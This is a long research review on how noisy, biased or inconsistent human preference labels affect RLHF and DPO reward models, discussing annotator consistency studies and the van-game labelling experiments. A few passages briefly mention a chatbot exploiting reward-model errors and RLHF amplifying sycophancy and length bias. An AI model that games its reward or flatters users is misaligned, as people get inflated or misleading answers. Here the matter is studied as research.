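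Standard corrections for noise may not help with misreported comparisons. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that certain training objectives rank any two candidate reward functions as they would with correct labels, as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. But the proof assumes the same error rate for all labels, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling* argues that complex or ambiguous prompts typically produce more disagreement than simple ones.

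The pairs that people find hardest to compare may matter most. If annotators split evenly, the two responses may be equally good, or one may contain a serious flaw that few people noticed. Xing advises being especially suspicious of even splits on safety questions. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, accuracy on safety questions held up fairly well under noise, staying between 74% and 90% unless every label was random. But the noise was artificial, so we can learn little from the result about flaws that annotators overlook.

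### When a smaller gap matters

If a developer only wanted the chatbot to give the highest-scoring response, it wouldn't matter whether that response led by 2 or by 1. But developers usually include a penalty for departing from the starting model, partly to stop the chatbot from exploiting errors in the reward model. They maximise

average reward − λ × KL,

where the KL divergence measures how far the chatbot has moved from the starting model and λ sets the size of the penalty. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives the standard solution. The best chatbot produces each response with a probability proportional to

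(starting probability) × exp(reward / λ).

Only the ratio of the reward to the penalty weight λ matters, so halving every reward has the same effect as doubling λ. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often and λ is 1. With the true gap of 2, training raises A's share to 88%. With the gap of 1 that the reward model learned from careless labels, A's share rises only to 73%, as it would with the true gap and a λ of 2.

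A developer can undo a uniform shrinkage by halving λ, and might do so because it improves the chatbot, without knowing about the careless labels. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, finds the same relationship in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on labels without a separate reward model. The penalty and the annotators' noise appear in the DPO formula only as a ratio, which users set as a single number.

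Lowering that number doesn't always have the expected effect, because it also slows learning. In Kruzhilov's experiment with a small language model, reducing it from 0.01 to 0.002 let the model move further from its starting point, and the divergence rose from 0.54 to 0.83 per token. At 0.0005, the smallest value tested, the model barely moved. Developers may therefore have to adjust the learning rate too.

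Small gaps between reward scores can slow ordinary RLHF too. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training inefficient if it gives the chatbot's responses very similar scores. If annotators' mistakes had shrunk every gap by the same factor, multiplying all the scores by a constant would restore the gaps.

Adjusting the penalty can't fix uneven shrinkage. Suppose one answer to a medical question is better by 3, but annotators notice so little of the difference that the learned gap is 0.5. On a question about formatting, one answer is better by 1, and annotators notice the whole difference. If the chatbot initially gives each answer half the time and λ is 1, training raises the better medical answer's share to 62% and the better-formatted answer's share to 73%. With the correct gap, the better medical answer's share would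 have reached 95%. A lower penalty would increase both shares, but the chatbot would still improve more on formatting.

A lower penalty also increases the harm from reversed rankings. In the length example, the reward model scored the longer, worse response B 0.5 higher than A. If the chatbot starts out giving A and B equally often, training with λ = 1 raises B's share to 62%. Halving λ raises it to 73%, and setting λ to 0.1 raises it above 99%. So a developer who lowers the penalty to make up for random mistakes will also strengthen any bias that annotators share.

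*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a general version of this result. Training changes the average level of any trait, such as length or flattery, in proportion to the covariance between that trait and the exponential of the scaled reward, calculated across the starting model's responses. If longer responses tend to have higher values of that exponential, the trained chatbot will write longer responses, whether or not they are better.

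### Ratings of strength

Annotators who rate how much better one response is than another can directly understate how strong their preference is. According to Lambert and colleagues, RLHF inherited assumptions from earlier fields, including the idea that all preferences can be measured.

Errors in such ratings seem to have little effect on how a reward model ranks responses. *Beyond Binary Preferences* shifted the ratings in its training data, and accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean ratings. But RewardBench tests only which response gets the higher score, so the result doesn't show whether the reward model still learned how much better each response was.

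Whitfill and Slocum used their labellers' unpaid bids to test whether preference strength is worth collecting. They suggest dividing each labeller's bids by the standard deviation of those bids. This would correct for a labeller who halves every bid, but not for one who understates only large differences.

One experiment used pairs of chatbots that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeller could judge which chatbot she preferred overall. Training on her bids favoured a chatbot she liked at least as much as the other in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training only on which responses she preferred.

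They then trained a chatbot on their full dataset. Using the bids made almost no difference to how often the preferred response ranked higher (51.6% with the bids, 51.1% without). The difference was larger when they gave more weight to pairs with higher bids (56.7% with, 52.8% without). On pairs that differed mainly in style, using the bids made the results worse (55.6% with, 66.7% without).

So even unpaid bids seem to contain useful information about preference strength. But several of these tests used the labellers' own judgements or bids as the standard. If labellers consistently undervalued a certain kind of improvement, such as the correction of an error they hadn't noticed, those tests could not have detected it.

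Response times might reveal how strong a preference is without annotators having to report it. In the experiment with tilted bars, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Xing calculates that a single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference, while the response time revealed a little. Response times would probably reveal less when annotators read long answers, because they may be slow for many other reasons, including the length of the answers.

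### Bids on AI-written text

In *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) used a version of the BDM mechanism to measure how much people value AI-written text. Each of 117 American participants read four unnamed chatbots' responses to requests for an explanation of opportunity cost, an email to a manager and advice on a holiday. They rated the responses for qualities such as clarity, prose and originality, chose one chatbot and bid between $0 and $15 for access to it.

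Karim told participants that a random price would determine whether they bought access, but nobody paid or received anything based on their bids. He therefore describes the bids as hypothetical or only weakly incentivised.

The average bid was $6.70, and 12.8% of participants bid nothing. Since nobody knows what access was worth to them, these figures can't show whether they under-reported. The bids also varied almost as much as random numbers would. Their standard deviation was $4.21, while numbers picked at random from $0 to $15 would have a standard deviation of $4.33 and an average of $7.50. The cluster of zeros suggests that people weren't all answering at random, but the range on offer could still have strongly influenced their bids, as it did in experiments with cards of known value.

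People who gave their chosen chatbot higher ratings for style did not bid significantly more for it. Karim estimates that each extra point on the style index went with a bid 52 cents higher, with a standard error of 65 cents. That is compatible with no effect, but also with an effect of well over a dollar per point. Karim concludes that users expect good writing as a baseline and won't pay extra for it, but accepts that the lack of real payment may have hidden an effect.

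Gemini was the most popular chatbot, chosen by 35% of participants, but the 31% who chose Grok bid more on average ($8.10 versus $6.50). This doesn't show that prices and choices rank the same options differently, because each person bid on only one chatbot. The averages compare different people, who may differ in how much money they have or how often they use AI. To test whether bids reverse the order of someone's choices, an experimenter would need the same person to bid on several responses and also choose between them.

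## Whether untrained labellers' answers reflect their preferences

When an annotator compares two responses to a real request, researchers have no known value to check her answer against, unlike Cason and Plott with their $2 card. Researchers can only ask her again, perhaps after a delay, in different words or with the responses in the opposite order. If her answer changes, either her preference changed or at least one answer didn't reflect it.

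Several recent studies have found that annotators' answers often change, but it is much less clear that the annotators had no real preferences or under-reported the ones they had.

### Answers without opinions

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should find out whether annotators have preferences before working out how to combine them. It draws on about sixty years of research into surveys and decisions. In 1964 Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their answers to the same questions at another time. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

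People may also form a preference only when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference. Such a preference can be sincere and still change when the question changes. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% death rate.

Ghafouri and colleagues place annotators' answers on a spectrum according to how much information they contain about what the annotator values. Non-attitudes contain none, constructed preferences contain some, and genuine preferences contain the most, although even these may be unsettled. A separate category, measurement artifacts, covers answers that result from misreading a response or misunderstanding the scale.

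They propose telling these apart by checking whether an annotator answers consistently over time, across different wordings, when the order of the responses is reversed, and across questions about the same value. They describe the order check but don't carry it out.

According to the abstract of *Position*, annotators' answers often fail to reflect their genuine preferences. The paper's conference listing claims only that the assumption that answers reflect preferences "warrants systematic examination".

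### Scoring the same response twice

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether people's scores were consistent over time in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' responses out of 100. They looked for pairs of near-identical items that the same person had scored, and counted scores that differed by 15 points or more as inconsistent.

The paper reports that 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%, were inconsistent. But its robustness check, with the same similarity threshold, gives 24,138 of 43,933, or 55%. The higher rate fits better with the paper's average difference of 23.7 points across all pairs. If only 20% of pairs differed by 15 points or more, those pairs would have to differ by over 58 points on average, whereas the 44 pairs studied most closely differed by 35.

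Both rates probably overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 70, the annotator gave different scores to different responses, as a person with preferences would. This may also be why the rate in the robustness check stayed between 54% and 55% however similar two prompts were required to be, because matching prompts more closely doesn't make the responses more alike.

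That leaves 44 cases in which someone gave different scores to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these by what they thought had gone wrong.

| Type of answer | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
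| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a user's remark about people who lead insurrections | 63 and 85 |

The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of these cases, but the share among all annotators' answers may differ, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent. They acknowledge that they can't tell from these cases how common non-attitudes are among consistent answers.

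The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content. They classified all 18 inconsistencies about greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but that result follows largely from this criterion. If annotators don't care how a chatbot says hello, random labels on greetings should do little damage. Non-attitudes matter more when one response is better and the annotator would care if she understood why.

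Scores may also be less stable than choices. Someone who gives a greeting 50 one day and 100 the next may be using the scale differently, and might still have preferred that greeting to the same alternative on both days. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares pairwise choices with ratings for experts' aesthetic judgements. Individual experts' rankings correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when they made pairwise choices and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave ratings. Some experts gave the highest or lowest score in 10% of their ratings, and others in 81%. Pairwise labels aren't affected by how people use a scale, so inconsistent scores in PRISM are only indirect evidence about them.

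### The same request in different words

Ghafouri and colleagues used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) for the check on wording. In that study, 100 Americans recruited through Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants, each rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100. They saw an example of a request at each end of the scale and otherwise relied on their own values. This task also differs from pairwise labelling, because participants rated requests rather than responses.

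Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests. They judged that three of the pairs asked for the same thing in different words.

| Subject of the two requests | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | People whose ratings differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
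| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Many people changed their rating of the app requests, but the changes almost cancelled out, so collecting more ratings would reduce the effect of this inconsistency. The reactor requests are more worrying because people rated one of them 15 points lower on average. One person rated the first version 100 and the second 0. Collecting more ratings would give a more precise estimate of the average difference but wouldn't reduce it.

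The wording alone may not have caused this. The first reactor request was to increase reactivity while "ignoring alarms", and the second was to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Someone could reasonably find the first more sinister. The Goldman Sachs requests aren't equivalent either, since one concerns senior executives in general and the other the current chief executive. A single researcher made these judgements, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that others might disagree.

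In the other four pairs, one request was supposed to be more harmful. In 7.9% of cases, someone rated the supposedly milder request at least 16 points higher. These ratings are the closest thing in the data to a wrong pairwise label, because they put the requests in the wrong order. One person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version.

The paper's headline rate for PluriHarms is much higher, at 36% (240 of 673). It includes every difference of 15 points or more across all seven pairs. In about 106 of those 240 cases, the annotator rated the more harmful request higher, as Ghafouri and colleagues thought annotators should. Their own later analysis counts those answers as consistent.

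### Do inconsistent annotators under-report harm?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that when they split the annotators at the median level of inconsistency, the more consistent half rated requests as more harmful, by 13.2 points on average. If that half were right, the other half would be under-reporting harm.

However, this analysis used a different measure of inconsistency, and it didn't involve repeated questions. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator and theme, they calculated

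inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of random groups of her ratings.

A ratio well below 1 means she rated requests on the same theme more similarly than requests picked at random. But Li and colleagues deliberately wrote the requests on each theme to range from benign to clearly harmful.

Suppose one annotator reads five requests about self-harm and rates them 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80, because some come from worried parents and others from people seeking dangerous instructions. If her ratings on other themes are just as spread out, her ratio is about 1. A second annotator rates anything that mentions self-harm around 90 and anything about office life around 10, so her ratio is close to 0. The second annotator is far more consistent by this measure, but the first may be reading more carefully.

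This could also explain why the more consistent annotators gave higher ratings. Someone who treats every mention of a dangerous subject as harmful will have a low ratio and a high average. The scale's upper limit may also contribute, because a person who rates most self-harm requests near 100 has little room to vary. Neither explanation requires the less consistent annotators to have under-reported their preferences.

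Removing inconsistent annotators also seems to have a smaller effect than the paper's abstract implies. According to the abstract, it shifts average ratings by over 13 points, but 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves of the group. Removing one half moves the group's average by only half that gap, or about 6.6 points.

According to the abstract, removing the inconsistent annotators also flips the majority label, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote, counting a rating above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 of the 150 labels flipped when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 flipped when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150, but removing the inconsistent annotators flipped only 17, or 11.3%.

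Removing a random half of the annotators would probably also flip some labels. Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline requests, with 64% in the middle of the intended range of harm, and a small change in who votes can easily flip the labels on those.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other personal traits barely predicted who had a high ratio. Most annotators' ratios were below 1, so their ratings weren't simply random. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of people's preferences about robots' actions, measures consistency more directly by having every participant answer the same 20 questions twice, with nothing changed between attempts.

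### What a changed answer can mean

In a small experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants supplied questions they had asked ChatGPT and compared two answers to each, one of which drew on personal information about them. They could say that either answer was much better or slightly better, or that the two were about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

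The labellers preferred the same answer the second time in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers concluded that slight preferences were too unreliable to use and tested their reward model only on the strong ones. That seems hasty, since with so few people and comparisons the difference could easily be due to chance. Some labellers who changed their answers may also have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

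Still, the pattern is what we would expect if people find close calls harder, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

A 68% repeat rate can look like evidence that people are mostly guessing, but it is compatible with fairly clear preferences. Suppose an annotator chooses response A with probability p each time, and that her second choice doesn't depend on her first. She gives the same answer twice with probability

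p² + (1 − p)².

This equals 68% when p is 80%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who chooses A 80% of the time values it about 1.4 log-odds units more than the alternative, which is a substantial difference.

Annotators would also repeat 68% of their answers if they had fixed preferences about 36% of pairs and flipped a coin for the rest. Most labels would then contain no information, whereas in the earlier case every label contains some. Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because all three answers would match 52% of the time in both. With ten answers to each pair, all ten would match 11% of the time in the earlier case and 36% in this one. But annotators would probably remember their previous answers if they were asked the same question ten times.

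Ghafouri and colleagues accept that unstable answers can be useful. They agree that an annotator who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on, even though she would contradict herself on more than a third of repeats. They object that a standard noise model treats her the same as an annotator who has no preference, or one who is responding to the wording or the order.

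Averaging over many people deals with the first of these problems fairly well, because the average can be very stable even when individual answers are noisy. *LLMAdBench* (2026) measures which ways of placing advertisements in chatbots' responses people prefer. The researchers repeatedly split their data in half at random and estimated people's preferences from each half. The reliability of the estimates was 0.975 for labelled advertisements and 0.966 for unlabelled ones, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

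A stable average can still reflect something other than quality. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. Repeating the experiment with more people would presumably give the same result, but it wouldn't reflect a preference for any of the stockings. *LLMAdBench* guards against position bias by randomising the order of the responses. This can't remove a bias towards longer answers, because changing an answer's position doesn't change its length.

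An annotator may also change her answer for a good reason, such as noticing an error or getting better at the task. *IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset about persuasion aimed at teenagers, includes 749 pairs of labels from the beginning and end of the annotation process so that researchers can study how annotators' skills develop. If an annotator improves with practice, her two answers should differ on some items, and the later one is probably better.

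Carelessness is another possible explanation. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that it can't fully explain the inconsistencies, because they varied with the content and remained among people who passed attention checks. This suggests that the inconsistencies didn't come only from people who ignored the task altogether, but someone could still pass a simple check and then skim a long answer.

### Failing to notice a switched choice

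In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) argues that developers who collect one label per pair implicitly assume that the result doesn't depend on how they ask. He challenged this assumption by testing whether annotators know what they have chosen, using a method from psychology called choice blindness. In the original experiments, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters then secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and many explained in detail why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

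Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific and gave each of them 20 pairs of AI responses from the HH-RLHF preference dataset. Participants saw both responses side by side and picked the better one. For ten of the pairs, they then had to explain their choice on a page that showed only one response, under a heading that identified it as their choice. For four of those ten, the page showed the response they had rejected.

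Participants objected in 18 of 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant chose an explanation that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then showed a response that wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for being "specific and accurate".

The switch happened after participants had chosen, so the 91% who didn't object hadn't necessarily chosen badly. On a real annotation platform, the label is the original click. The result shows that people don't firmly remember or defend choices between unfamiliar texts, but they may still have preferred one text when they saw both.

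Their explanations support the same conclusion. In 69 cases, people gave reasons that matched the response they had chosen, even though they were looking at the other one. In 42 cases, their reasons matched the switched response, and in 71 their reasons were too vague to match either. Language models did most of this sorting, with some manual checking, so the exact split is uncertain. But people who gave specific reasons without objecting were more likely to describe their true choice than the switched one.

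Choice blindness may be better evidence that preferences are easy to change. Wu cites earlier experiments in which switching a photograph affected which face people later chose, and false feedback about people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. An annotator's preferences could drift if an interface misreported her past choices to her.

Wu also found that his participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels 56% of the time, barely better than chance. But this figure measures agreement between different people, not whether the same person would give the same answer twice. He leaves repeated labelling to future work.

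In a separate experiment, Wu reversed some of the HH-RLHF labels at random and trained reward models on the result. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average gap between a small model's scores for chosen and rejected responses. Halving the gap in a larger model required reversing 33%. The small model's accuracy on new pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, and by 4.5 with 30% reversed. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss a lot of erratic labelling.

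The damage was much greater when Wu reversed the labels on the hardest 30% of pairs, where annotators are presumably least sure. This probably exaggerates the harm from unsure annotators, because Wu reversed every one of those labels, whereas someone who guesses gets about half of them right.

### Consistent answers to a different question

An annotator can also pass every consistency check without reporting what the developer wants to know. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could give the same answers year after year, and their labels would reflect genuine preferences about different things. Averaging those labels would produce a reward model that matched none of the three people's preferences.

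*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) may contain a case of this. Annotators rated how similar two AI responses were, then rated some of the pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Each annotator's ratings were highly stable, but different annotators agreed only modestly about how similar two responses were in meaning (0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed more about form (0.61). Annotators probably had their own settled ideas of what counts as the same meaning.

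Annotators can disagree because their tastes differ or because their answers are unreliable. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two experts agreed 71% of the time. Two people with identical preferences would agree that often if each picked the report they preferred 83% of the time. The experts agreed more about law than about the arts, so differences in taste probably played some part. But without repeated answers from each expert, the researchers can't tell how much of the disagreement came from taste and how much from unreliability.

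Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria, since repeating a question can't reveal a consistent misunderstanding. Without these interviews, a developer might keep annotators who consistently misread the instructions and drop those who are struggling to apply them correctly.

None of these studies randomly assigned annotators to training or no training and then compared their labels with a preference known in advance. They show that untrained people's answers often vary, but they don't measure how far those answers are from their true preferences or whether training would bring them closer. To measure that, researchers have to decide themselves which option is better, as economists do when they print a value on a card.

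## Experiments that train labellers on a known reward

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues came closest to giving labellers an equivalent of Cason and Plott's $2 card in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). They taught people a simple computer game in which every move has a fixed score, then asked them to compare pairs of paths. The researchers had set the scores, so they could check the labels against the scores.

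Players steer a delivery van around a grid of roads. They lose 1 point for each move on ordinary road and 2 for each move on brick. A coin adds 1 point and a roadblock subtracts 1. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, running into a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the game. People first played on practice maps that introduced these rules one or two at a time. They then saw pairs of short paths, mostly three moves long, and said which was better.

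This task differs from Cason and Plott's card task in two ways. Their sellers could earn more by naming the right price, whereas these labellers received a flat fee. The $2 card also has one correct price, but the scores in the van game don't determine which of two paths is better, because the path that has earned more so far may leave the van in a worse position.

### Two ways to compare paths

Researchers who train AI systems on people's comparisons of paths usually assume that people choose by partial return, which is the sum of the rewards along the path. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people choose by regret instead, which measures how far the path falls short of the best available behaviour. Calculating regret requires the value of each position, meaning the most the van could still earn from there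 if someone drove it perfectly. In a game without chance,

regret = value of first position − (rewards along the path + value of last position).

Suppose two paths start from a position worth 48. Path A earns 1 point and ends at a position worth 45. Path B loses 1 point and ends at a position worth 49. A's regret is 48 − (1 + 45) = 2. B's is 48 − (−1 + 49) = 0, so no other path could have beaten it. Partial return favours A by 2 points, and regret favours B by 2. (These numbers are slightly too generous for the van game, where a coin can at best cancel the cost of a move, but the two rules can disagree there in the same way.)

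Under the Bradley–Terry model's logistic formula, someone who follows partial return chooses A 88% of the time, and someone who follows regret chooses A 12% of the time. Both may know the scores perfectly and answer sincerely. The second person hasn't misreported her preference, but a developer who mistakenly assumes she is judging partial return will wrongly infer from her labels that B's moves earned more than A's.

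The rules also differ when outcomes depend on luck. Buying a winning lottery ticket has a higher partial return than buying a losing one, but both purchases are equally bad decisions under the regret rule if the ticket cost more than it was worth on average.

### What people do without a rule

In 2022, Knox and colleagues taught the van game to people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, without telling them how to compare paths. After removing those who seemed not to understand the game, they had 1,812 labels from 50 people.

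The researchers scored each rule by averaging −log(probability the rule gave to the chosen label), so lower is better. Partial return scored 0.62, equivalent to giving the chosen label a probability of about 54%. Regret scored 0.57 (about 57%), and a coin toss would score 0.69 (50%). Regret therefore fit people's choices better, but neither rule predicted them well. The researchers had deliberately made the best route hard to see from most positions, so some people may have tried to follow regret and miscalculated.

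Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the design of the labelling page can influence which they judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set out to influence which of the two people judge.

### Showing people the numbers

In the first experiment, 39 people saw each path's partial return while they labelled, 43 saw its regret (under the name "opportunity cost") and 42 saw neither. Everyone answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody told them to use the numbers.

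Labellers used partial return and regret when they could see them. Partial return matched 75% of the labels from people who could see it, compared with 49% of the control group's. For regret, the figures were 76% and 56%.

Some of this increase may have come from the choice of pairs, because the groups labelled different ones. In some pairs, one path ended the game in fewer than three moves. These made up 46% of the pairs shown to the partial-return group, 41% of those shown to the regret group, and only 21% of those shown to the control group. If these pairs were easier to judge, the control group had a harder task. The researchers also lost their record of how many people they had excluded for misunderstanding the game.

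This method can't help a developer in practice, because anyone who could calculate these numbers would already know the reward and wouldn't need labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present it as a test of how easily people can be influenced.

### Training people to follow a rule

The second experiment had three groups of ten people, and each group labelled the same 500 pairs, 50 per person. The control group learned only the game. The second group also learned to calculate partial return, called the "score so far". The third group instead learned the game and how to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which ranks paths that start from the same position in the same order as regret does.

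In training, people first practised the calculation with feedback and labelled six pairs without guidance. They then learned the rule, saw a worked example and labelled six more pairs with feedback. Next they learned which ways of choosing to avoid. The partial-return group, for instance, learned not to base their choices on how much the van looked likely to score later. After a final six practice pairs with feedback, everyone labelled the 50 real pairs without help.

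Partial return matched 75.5% of the labels from the group trained on it, compared with 53.7% of the control group's. For regret, the figures were 75.4% and 68.8%. The increase for regret would be only moderately strong evidence even if every label were independent, and labels from the same ten people are not independent.

The groups also differed in the question they answered, not only in their training. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while the trained groups had to say which path had the higher "score so far" or "biggest possible final score". The trained people were calculating scores, so the experiment can't show how they would have answered a question about their preferences. Even so, about a quarter of their labels disagreed with the rule they had just learned.

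A follow-up tested whether the training carries over to a new task. People learned a rule in the van game and then labelled paths in a game with different scores, where a ship has to reach Earth. This is closer to what a developer could do, which is to teach a rule in a game with known rewards and then collect labels on a task with unknown rewards. Partial-return training raised agreement with that rule from 60% to 86%. Regret training had no effect, with 73% agreement in both groups.

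Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues blame fatigue. On a seven-point scale, people trained on regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for those trained on partial return. But 2.4 is still near the "very easy" end. People trained on regret also rated their skill at the calculation lower, at 4.6 compared with 6.0, so the calculation may have been the bigger obstacle.

### Changing only the question

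In the third experiment, the researchers taught no rule and asked each group of nine people one of three questions: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Asking about immediate outcomes raised agreement with partial return from 55% to 65%. Asking about decision-making barely changed agreement with regret, which was 69% compared with 70% for the neutral question. People already leaned towards regret, so the neutral question may have elicited it nearly as well.

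The researchers then added tunnels that move the van to a random tunnel elsewhere on the map. This randomness makes regret differ from a third rule, the change in expected return, which adds the rewards to the change in the position's value, including the effects of luck. The question about decision-making again did not increase agreement with regret. A question meant to encourage the third rule, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", barely increased agreement with that rule, but by one measure it made the labels fit regret significantly better. Developers who reword a question therefore can't assume that annotators will interpret it as intended.

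### Whether better fit produced better driving

The researchers also learned a reward function from each group's labels and checked how often a van that maximised it drove near-optimally, meaning that it got more than 90% of the way from random driving to perfect driving. The last column of the table compares each group with its control group.

| Intervention | Target rule | People (treated, control) | Agreement without it | Agreement with it | Learned reward |
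|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Partial return | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Showing the numbers | Regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
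| New question | Partial return | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| New question | Regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| New question, game with chance | Regret | 10, 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |
| New question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10, 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |

The learned reward usually improved, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged this from graphs and did not test it statistically. In two cases the reward improved even though agreement with the target rule fell slightly. With so few people per group, some of these differences may reflect who happened to be in each group.

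In one case, training people to follow partial return greatly increased agreement with the rule but made the learned reward worse, probably because partial return omits information needed to drive the van well. Suppose each move loses 1 point, but a developer believes it earns 1 point. He overestimates every three-move path by 6 points, so his predictions about which of two such paths people will choose stay the same. But under his mistaken reward, the van should drive around forever rather than hurry to its destination.

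The mistake can be detected only in pairs where one path ends sooner, and 72 of the 500 pairs were of this kind. The learned reward improved when the researchers added 50 computer-labelled pairs in which one path reached the destination early. The learned reward can therefore be wrong even when labellers follow the developer's rule closely.

### Conformity and honest reporting

A developer could use two of these methods, training and rewording, without knowing the true reward. But the results don't show that these methods help people report preferences they would otherwise have misreported. The same kind of training moved one group towards partial return and another towards regret. These rules often give opposite answers about the same two paths, so at least one group must have moved towards something other than what its members would have wanted to report.

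A price becomes more accurate as it moves closer to the $2 on a card, but a label that moves closer to a rule becomes more accurate only if the labeller was trying to apply that rule. If she wasn't, she has learned to use the researchers' rule instead of her own criteria.

After the training experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked the labellers how often they agreed that the path their rule favoured was really better, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). People trained on regret averaged 6.3, and those trained on partial return averaged 4.2. The partial return group apparently followed a rule that they often thought was wrong. Their labels also fitted regret worse than the control group's did, so the training had moved them away from the rule that untrained people were closer to.

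If regret is closer than partial return to what people mean by a better path, training labellers on partial return made their labels less honest, even though the labels fit the developer's assumption better. The van labellers lost nothing by following a rule they disagreed with, whereas the Osaka bidders mostly ignored advice to bid truthfully when it would have cost them money.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people turn a reward into a label without changing the reward, and they don't claim to have uncovered hidden preferences. This is a reasonable description of a game with fixed scores, and they have some evidence for it. If training had only taught people the scores better, their labels should have fitted both the partial-return and regret rules better, but partial-return training worsened the fit with regret. Outside a game, it would be harder to tell whether training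 had changed people's preferences or only how they expressed them. Training in valuation experiments has the same problem.

Conformity may still be useful to a developer, because if annotators and the training algorithm use the same rule, the developer can at least interpret the labels correctly. But the improved fit is not evidence that annotators had been under-reporting anything.

The experiments also can't show how often ordinary recruits mislabel paths, because the researchers excluded anyone who scored too low on a test of the rules or who ever preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. This removed 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the experiment with three questions. Those who remained were "untrained" only in that they had no labelling rule.

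In the training experiment, the researchers removed nine of the 19 people in the control group and nine of the 19 trained on partial return, but only one of the 11 trained on regret. Learning to think about the van's future may have helped people understand the game. The uneven removals also left the control group more heavily selected than the regret group, so the 6.6-point difference between them may understate the effect of regret training.

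### Beliefs about what the AI can do

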